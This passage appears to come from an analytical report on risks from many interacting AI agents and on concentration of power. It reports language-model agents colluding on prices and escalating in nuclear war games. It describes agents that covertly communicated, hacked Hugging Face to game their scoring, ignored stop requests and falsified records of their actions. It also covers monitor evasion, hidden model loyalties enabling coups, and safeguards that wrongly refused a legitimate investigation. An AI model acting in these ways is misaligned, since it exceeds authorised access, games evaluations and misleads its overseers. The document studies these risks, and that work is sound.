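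It is hard to keep prices that high. If all four firms charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. One that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each of the others with 0.08. Lee measured how well the firms resisted this temptation by the share of the extra monopoly profit that they captured:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
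|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT firms did badly because they charged more than a monopolist would have and lost customers. Something similar happened in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini games, where prices froze at 3.00 and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

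The market with one of each model is the most encouraging result for people who want many different AIs, since its average price was only 6% above the competitive price. But half of its 20 games still ended with some collusion, and its difference from the same-model markets is not statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixed markets. Mixing models also doesn't reliably prevent collusion, because Gemini and Claude together captured more of the monopoly profit than either did alone.

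Gemini did the most to raise prices, opening with the highest price, but in mixed markets DeepSeek and Claude slightly undercut it and earned more. A law that punished only the firm that led prices upwards would therefore miss the firms that profited most.

Having more sellers may bring prices closer to the competitive level, but the evidence is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 22% above that level with two language-model agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Giving the two agents different data reduced the gap from 22% to 7%. But *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level in a market where five firms choose how much to produce. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that the way a seller sets up its agent affects prices, so a regulator could not judge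 an agent just by reading its instructions and checking which model it uses.

### Why testing agents in pairs is not enough

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. One agent may act on information that another lacks, or pass on an error that the next agent makes worse. Examining each agent separately cannot reveal these problems.

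Testing two models at a time is better, but it can still mislead. In Lee's six two-model markets, the firms captured an average of 36% of the extra monopoly profit. In the market with all four models, they captured 2%, so the two-model tests would have made the full market look much worse than it was. In the *Fragility* experiments, adding a third agent made collusion worse, so tests with two would have understated it.

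No one can test every combination of models either. Twenty models make 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, before counting different instructions or several copies of the same model. Watching the agents after release would catch some problems that tests miss, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide signals in messages that look ordinary even to someone who reads all of them.

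### Escalation in a crisis

Two sides can also threaten each other until they fight, as each answers with a bigger threat and backing down looks worse each time. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simple simulated conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

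In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer simulations with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an action and secretly chose their real one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice had changed knew it was an accident.

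Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of nuclear moves.

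GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost every game without one and used nuclear weapons in 17% of them, but with a deadline it won 75% of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Rivals that had learned to expect restraint were unprepared. A safety test without a deadline would therefore have been very misleading about this model. Payne notes, however, that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change.

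These results are better evidence of how models play a war game than of what they would do with real weapons. The scenarios often included warnings that retreat would be disastrous, and the models may have treated the games as fiction. No people played the same games for comparison. Private owners' agents will mostly have smaller disputes, over contracts or suspected hacking. The models' refusal to concede could still matter if two companies let their agents handle such a dispute and neither agent ever offers a compromise.

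### Using up what everybody shares

Five owners send fishing agents to a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double by the next, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the fishing can continue forever. If one agent takes 15, its owner gains 5 tonnes at once. The lake then starts the next month 10 tonnes short, but the other four owners bear most of that loss. If all five agents take 15 tonnes, only 25 remain, which grow to 50. The agents can catch all 50 in the second month, leaving none.

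Computing services can run out in the same way. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing shared an internal service for installing software. The service broke down under their heavy use on 4 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI owned both the agents and the service, so it could rebuild the service and change the rules. If the agents had belonged to rival companies, each might have waited for the others to cut back.

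### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI then resumed testing how well its models could hack. It meant most of the agents to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from Redwood Research and the AI evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They broke into dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

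No person had told them to do this. Many had impossible tasks and kept trying to find a way to pass. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. The attack did not improve their scores.

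The agents also influenced one another. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. Others noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. One paused for this reason, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. But the agents also sometimes got in each other's way or ignored requests to stop.

Hugging Face caught the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, although one of its teams had noticed some of the forbidden communication in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also reached other companies' systems. OpenAI called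 the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training.

The incident is strong evidence that one private actor can seriously harm another without meaning to. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But for several days his company could not have known whether the cause was a failed test or a criminal. A victim in that position might retaliate against the wrong party, or treat an accident as a deliberate attack.

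The incident is much weaker evidence about agents with rival owners. These agents all belonged to OpenAI, the same model drove most of the attack, and they had similar problems to solve, so they had good reasons to cooperate. Agents from competing companies might share less, or sabotage one another. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards and set the agents tasks that involved hacking, so nobody can use the incident to estimate how often an ordinary personal agent would attempt a similar attack.

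Some details are also uncertain because the three outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. To analyse more than a thousand very long records, they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Personal agents in the open

Agents with many different owners met on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. It had close links to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people can run themselves. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the people behind Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. The founder also said that his own agent had built the whole site without any code written by a person.

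Researchers have measured something much smaller. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined agents sharing risky instructions and how others responded, using an archive of 14,490 agents, 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. Because there were far fewer comments than posts, at least 85% of the posts had no recorded reply.

The study treats every post as the work of an autonomous agent, which is doubtful. An owner can tell an agent what to write, and the site's software scheduled agents to visit about every four hours whether or not they had anything to say. The security company Wiz also found a serious flaw in the site, described in its report *Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control*, which *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. A post about agents plotting together might therefore come from an agent, its owner or an intruder. The archive can show that risky instructions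 circulated, but not who first thought of them.

### What people gain from having many systems

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge they leave out nearly all the benefits of having many AI systems. Ordinary people may get a larger share of what AI produces if they can choose between several providers. Agents could also help their owners cooperate by searching for compromises people missed or checking that both sides keep an agreement.

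Separate systems can also act as checks on one another. In Lee's experiment, customers did far better with four different models than with four copies of Claude. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI's security team did, which could not have happened if one company had run everything. If a model develops a dangerous fault, a hospital that depends on it can switch to another, provided that one doesn't have the same fault.

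Mutual checking works only if the agents do not help one another deceive the checker. OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7% of the records it examined contained successful falsification, though always on a small scale. If a company used copies of one model to supervise each other, the copies might cooperate in the same way. A supervisor built by a competitor would have less in common with the agents it watched, and its owner would have a reason to report what it found.

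Having many owners does not guarantee different systems. A thousand shopkeepers may all rent the same pricing model because it is the cheapest or the best. Their customers could then pay prices closer to those of Lee's four Claude firms than to those of the mixed market.

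## How a race can leave power in a few hands

If a thousand shopkeepers rent their AI pricing agents from one company, only that company controls the model they all depend on. A race that starts with many developers could leave most of the economy dependent in the same way. But in many industries the lead keeps moving from firm to firm, and no firm wins permanently. Power ends up with a few developers only if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

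A race can concentrate power through a *feedback loop*, in which a good model helps its owner build a better one. The model may earn money for chips, attract users who supply data, or do some of the research itself. These effects can compound until a small lead becomes a large one, or they can fade and let rivals catch up.

### Revenue that buys computing power

The company with the best model wins customers, spends their money on chips and trains a stronger model. Its advantage compounds if customers will pay a lot more for a model that is only a little better. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) argue that programmers will pay that much more because they care more about performance than price.

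The loop weakens if extra chips add little ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that imply a developer gains 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it doubles its training computation, and about 15 points when it uses ten times as much. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. So a company with twice its rival's computing power and equally good methods would be less than four months ahead, and it would need ten times as much to be about a year ahead. This comparison somewhat understates the value of chips, because a company also needs them to run experiments and serve customers.

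Outside investment makes an AI company's chip purchases less dependent on its sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment still pays for most of their spending. A company with a mediocre model can therefore keep competing for as long as investors are willing to fund it. But investors concentrate their money in very few companies. Tully and colleagues report that a handful of frontier developers took nearly half of all venture funding in 2025, and that model developers announced close to $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments. Funding on this scale can keep several companies level with one another and shut almost everyone else out.

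### Users who bring data

When an accountant corrects a model's tax calculation, the model's owner gets an example that no public website contains. If the owner is allowed to train on such corrections, the model improves and attracts more accountants, whose corrections can improve it further. This cycle strengthens when the examples are hard to get elsewhere and customers can't easily leave.

A leader's data advantage fades when new examples repeat old ones, or when rivals can get similar data in other ways. Rivals can hire accountants to write examples, have an AI generate practice tasks, or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model. Researchers disagree about how much data matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most progress credited to algorithms actually comes from improvements in data, and another study that implies data will not slow developers down.

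The market's history suggests that this loop has been weak so far. OpenAI had about half of the business market in 2023, along with the money and data that came with it, but lost nearly half of that share within two years. Customers could leave easily. The programming tool Cursor, for example, let its users switch to a rival developer's model on the day that model came out. Personal agents may be harder to leave if they store years of information about their users.

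### AI that speeds up AI research

A model can also help researchers build its successor. This loop doesn't depend on customers, so a company could run it with a model it never releases.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. If better algorithms make training 1% more efficient, the next model scores about 0.065 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That better model gives researchers more help, so they improve the algorithms again. If this second improvement is larger than 1%, each round adds more than the last, but if it is smaller, the gains shrink each round.

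Their condition is

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1,

where *r* is the return to research, *u* is the extra research effort from one more index point, and *c* is the number of index points gained from better algorithms. They put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and *c* at 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each index point adds at least 15% to research effort.

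The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. They would have to be ten to twelve times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

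Even a loop this weak could more than double the effect of every discovery. At 9% per point, an improvement of 1% leads to another 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on until the total levels off at about 2.4%.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that the gain per point has probably risen during that time. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of 2026, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. "Leading" is level 4 on an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

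Anthropic produced this figure from its own internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The figure describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

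Other bottlenecks could weaken the loop even if AI took over the reviewing. Experiments need chips, and some algorithms are close to their limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can shoot towards infinity only if the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new model took at least three months to train, progress could still be faster than exponential, but at most four generations would fit into a year.

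Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate is better evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself by mid-2026 than that it never will do so.

### What a lead of six months is worth

Suppose a leader starts with an ability of 1.5 and a follower with 1, and both improve every six months. With a fading loop, each gains 0.5 every time. With a steady loop, each gains half its current level. With an accelerating loop, each gains half the *square* of its current level.

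| Time | Fading loop (leader, follower) | Steady loop (leader, follower) | Accelerating loop (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| 6 months | 2, 1.5 | 2.3, 1.5 | 2.6, 1.5 |
| 12 months | 2.5, 2 | 3.4, 2.3 | 6.1, 2.6 |
| 18 months | 3, 2.5 | 5.1, 3.4 | 24.5, 6.1 |
| 24 months | 3.5, 3 | 7.6, 5.1 | 325, 24.5 |

A rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader may still become hopelessly weak. In the table, the follower always reaches the leader's level six months later. After two years, the leader is 17% more capable than the follower with a fading loop, 50% more capable with a steady one and about 13 times as capable with an accelerating one.

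The lead in months changes when the companies affect each other. Suppose the follower in the steady loop also closes a fifth of the gap every six months by copying the leader's methods. After two years it is about three months behind. If the leader instead takes some of the follower's customers, so that the follower grows by 40% every six months rather than 50%, the follower is about ten months behind after two years.

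Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it would let its holder overpower all rivals and dominate the world. Bostrom compares the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the usual gap between competitors in a technology race, which has tended to run from a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for instance, launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed about four months later.

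If that transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the next team has started, and can then use its AI to hold the others back. If it takes decades, several teams will go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought that a transition lasting months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

Bostrom considered whether the holder of a decisive advantage would use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom suggested that an AI pursuing its own goals might be less hesitant, because it would face less of the doubt and internal disagreement that hold back a human government. This argument is less persuasive if the AI obeys a company's directors, who would have doubts and disagreements of their own.

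Being 13 times as able is not necessarily a decisive advantage either, because nobody knows how ability in this sense turns into power. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. A company far ahead in those fields would be very good at hacking, but it might be no better than its rivals at winning an election or running a factory. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large differences in power.

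### How few companies lead

Three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (September 2026). An employee of Reflection, a company that develops open models and would gain if businesses moved away from closed ones, wrote the article. He took the figure from Tully and colleagues, whose employer, Menlo Ventures, has invested in Anthropic, the largest of the three providers.

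Tully and colleagues based the estimate on a November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers at American companies that were already using AI, so the number was ten months old when the article appeared. They asked what share of each company's AI work used each model, gave more weight to larger users, and checked the results against published accounts. The estimate therefore only approximates spending, and it leaves out consumers and the rest of the world.

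| Provider | Share in 2023 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

The three companies' combined share grew a great deal, but the leader was overtaken by a company that had less than a quarter of the leader's share two years earlier. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives more weight to large companies. The total for these three was 2,693 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025, so concentration hardly changed by this measure. Both totals are above 1,800, the level above which American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated.

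Open-weight models did not break up this market. Their share of business use fell from 19% to 11% in a year, although start-ups and independent developers used them more. Businesses also became more dependent on suppliers, buying 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% the year before. But the companies that sell those applications are much more varied. Start-ups took 63% of the revenue, and at least 50 AI products earned more than $100 million a year.

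Test scores also show that the lead changes often. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 different models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. This is strong evidence against the idea that the leading company automatically widens its lead.

Epoch AI's count of new leads is limited evidence that power changes hands, because it tracks models rather than owners. A company that replaces its own best model is counted again. By the published scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a new lead, however small, so chance may explain some of the changes.

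The gaps between companies may be more informative than the number of changes. The table turns each company's best score in June 2026 into months, assuming 15 points of progress a year.

| Company | Best score | Approximate gap to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | — |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | about a week |
| Google | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | 154.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 6 to 7 months |
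| Z.ai | 152.7 | 7 months |

Two companies were nearly level and several months ahead of everyone else, but others did not stay that far behind. A different index, published by Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked Meta third in September, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta's new models overtook OpenAI's in October. The evidence so far fits a small group of companies that can all catch one another and are far ahead of most other private actors.

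A few AI providers can have a lot of power over their customers even if they compete hard. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests because they wrongly classified the investigation as hacking. Several providers had similar rules, so switching between them would not have solved the problem. The World Economic Forum article reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

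### How AI could help a few people take over a state

A company that dominates its market still has to obey courts and police. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could free a small group, or even one person, from such limits. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did these people's work, and their makers had trained them to obey one leader, that leader would no longer need the cooperation of anyone who could refuse.

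The AI might also obey someone other than its official owner. A developer's chief executive, or a single engineer with enough access, could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. If that model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might eventually install one of them in its armed forces. Such a loyalty would be hard for people to detect at the speed AI systems now work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. According to Mint, automatic monitors checked every action, but only about 50 cases a week reached a human reviewer. Someone who also controlled the monitors could keep signs of the loyalty from reaching the reviewers.

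A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Davidson and colleagues worry that senior people at a developer or in government could use these systems' superhuman hacking, persuasion and military planning to gain enough power to stage a coup. Such exclusive access can arise when one developer pulls ahead of the rest. It can also arise inside a developer that is level with its rivals, if a few executives can use an unreleased model without their colleagues knowing what they ask it to do.

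In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described three forms a takeover might take. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks from within. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

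These three forms need different things. A private force would need factories, weapons and a way to hide them, so a lead in software would not be enough. An elected leader already commands an army and a civil service, and needs only to replace the people in them who would object. The second danger seems more plausible, and it doesn't require the leader's country to have the best AI in the world. But the argument depends on AI being able to replace most soldiers and officials. While a government still needs thousands of people to repair its vehicles and guard its prisons, they can refuse to cooperate.

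### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and newspapers need human writers and audiences. As AI takes over more of this work, people lose the influence they had from being needed, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

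Competition pushes companies and governments to hand control to AI. A company that keeps its human managers on principle may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that limits AI may fall behind one that does not. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. Companies that make their money without workers can use it to lobby for laws that suit them, while AI-written news shapes what voters think of those laws. At each step somebody has a good reason to give AI a little more control, and by the time most people object, they may be unable to change anything.

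Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), focus on the incentives of people who already have power. They compare AI with oil. Some governments that live on oil revenue have neglected their citizens' schools and rights because they did not depend on the citizens' work. A state that gets 90% of its taxes from wages would go broke if its people were too ill or badly educated to work. If that 90% came instead from a few AI companies, the state could neglect its people and stay rich, but it would have to keep the companies happy.

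Norway is a problem for the comparison because it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy with good public services. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, so a country may be able to avoid the curse if it prepares in time. Political scientists also dispute how often oil causes bad government, since bad government may have kept oil-dependent countries from developing other industries. Part of Drago and Laine's remedy is to spread AI that makes ordinary people more productive, so that they remain worth investing in. This is one of the better arguments for personal AI systems, although a person whose AI does all the work may not be needed either.

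### Armies, rivals and slow adoption

No AI company has an army. If one became a threat, a government could send police to its offices, cut the power to its data centres or arrest its directors. This is a good reason to doubt that a company will simply outgrow the state, and it makes a private army the least likely form of coup. But force offers no protection against a president or general who already commands the troops, and it fails if the troops depend on software secretly built to serve the plotters. It also doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment, in which nobody breaks the law.

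Rivals' ability to catch up quickly is a better safeguard against a single dominant company. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by an average of four months, and several closed developers are even closer, so a company would have little time to turn its lead into control. Rivals can also inspect each other's products, and a government that buys AI from several independent suppliers is less exposed to one supplier's hidden loyalties. But this safeguard depends on AI doing little to speed up AI research, since a four-month lag could be enormous if that feedback loop accelerated. It also doesn't stop an elected leader from concentrating power with an obedient system bought from any developer willing to sell one. And it makes the slower routes to concentrated power worse, because competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI.

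AI may also be adopted too slowly for anyone to seize power suddenly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the obstacles to using AI across an economy do not disappear just because developers produce models faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Public resistance can slow adoption further. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

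Slow adoption makes a coup by robot soldiers or automated officials a distant prospect. It gives less protection against a small group that secretly uses a new model to hack or plan, because the group doesn't have to wait for others to adopt it. Slow adoption also delays gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, perhaps by decades. A country could use that time to write new tax laws and protect its courts, provided that voters notice the problem while the government still needs voters' work.

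## How states respond to private developers and to each other

An AI company can frighten foreign governments even if the company's own government trusts it. Foreign officials may not believe that the company would keep its best models from its country's army. If those models were about to surpass people at almost everything, these officials would have to decide what to do before they knew how the company would use them. They would have roughly four options, and other states would respond to each.

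| Option | What it requires | What others may do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Chips, electricity, researchers and good security | Race too, steal the models, or attack before the project is finished |
| Take over domestic developers | Legal powers, and officials who can run a laboratory without driving its staff away | Treat the project as a weapons programme |
| Sabotage a rival | Knowledge of what the rival is building, and a way to stop it | Hide the project, protect it better, or retaliate |
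| Negotiate | A way to check that the other side keeps its promises | Keep the agreement, or cheat in secret |

A government can combine these responses. It might offer talks while preparing a cyberattack in case they fail, although the other side could take the preparations as proof that the offer was insincere.

### The case for a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over those without it, and thought the free world's survival would depend on staying ahead of China. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

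*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four beliefs behind this position: that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or soon will be. Rejecting any one of them leaves much less reason to hurry.

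Supporters of racing answer the worry about safety by arguing that slower development could also slow safety research, because researchers may need very capable models to work out how to make such models pursue the goals people intend. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on extra safety work. This fits the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be. But a lead helps only while it lasts, and a national programme gives the rival a reason to speed up.

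Aschenbrenner also expected the leader to use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that several things must go right first. China must not attack while the United States is building superintelligence. The United States must then persuade China to accept its rules, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It must also want such rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

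A programme like the Manhattan Project would probably bring private developers under state control, or at least state direction. That would address the fear of a company becoming too powerful for the government to restrain. But it would also give a few officials exclusive access to the strongest systems, which Davidson and colleagues think is one of the conditions that could make a coup possible. Strict security might drive good researchers away, and gathering all the work in one place would give an enemy a single target.

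### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the two main assumptions behind racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would be disastrous if both assumptions were true.

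The most direct danger is war. China could not be sure of winning a war against the United States, but its ability to destroy an American city in retaliation deters an attack. A superintelligence that could find and disable China's nuclear weapons would remove that deterrent. If Chinese leaders believed such a system was coming, they would have a reason to attack the data centres before it was ready, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited.

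Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. First, China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. Second, the United States might keep its project secret, but other countries could notice the construction, electricity use and movements of researchers. Third, China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

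Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the American models, China keeps up at little cost and the United States gains nothing by racing. Preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack. For now, successful theft seems more likely than not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state, and observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

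According to the argument about losing control, a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap, such as AI rapidly improving its own successors. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the danger early and could match or disrupt the leader's progress. A sudden leap would also leave researchers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. The owner's army could not stop a system capable of defeating every foreign army.

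Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could end democracy in the country that built it. The company, project leader or security agency controlling it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. A race would increase this danger because the builders would work quickly and in secret, and the public would have little say in whom the system obeyed.

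### Whether states would rather restrain themselves

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The two dilemmas differ in how a state ranks the four possible outcomes. The numbers below come from the two papers, and only their order within each column matters much.

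| Outcome for one state | Usual case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the numbers in the last column, a state doesn't need much trust in its rival. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

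That low threshold depends on their belief that joint restraint is far better than any other outcome. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would also hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs support their conclusion less than they claim. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring dominance, and say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but a state with these payoffs loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back (3 either way) and gains if its rival races (1 instead of 0), so it would still race if it had any doubt about its rival. Their conclusion therefore needs the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research, to make joint restraint worth more than racing alone. It would also follow if losing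 control of AI were worse than being dominated by a rival, a possibility they mention but leave out of the table.

### What a supporter of racing has to deny

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think superintelligence might not give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals. A country with the best future AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but have no such advantage over a country only one step behind. If so, the race carries less danger of war, but a country also gains less by winning it. Someone who wants to race can hardly accept this argument, since the reason for racing is that superintelligence would be decisive.

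The supporter's better argument is that rivals would not attack. A government could be confident enough in superintelligence to spend billions on it, but not confident enough to risk a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman's three exceptions leave out this possibility. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while many officials consider superintelligence science fiction. But they add that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

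The risk of losing control is harder to deny. The supporter would have to believe either that AI could improve too fast for rivals to respond but slowly enough for its makers to keep control, or that AI would do the safety work itself in time. Either belief could turn out to be true, but nobody can test it in advance.

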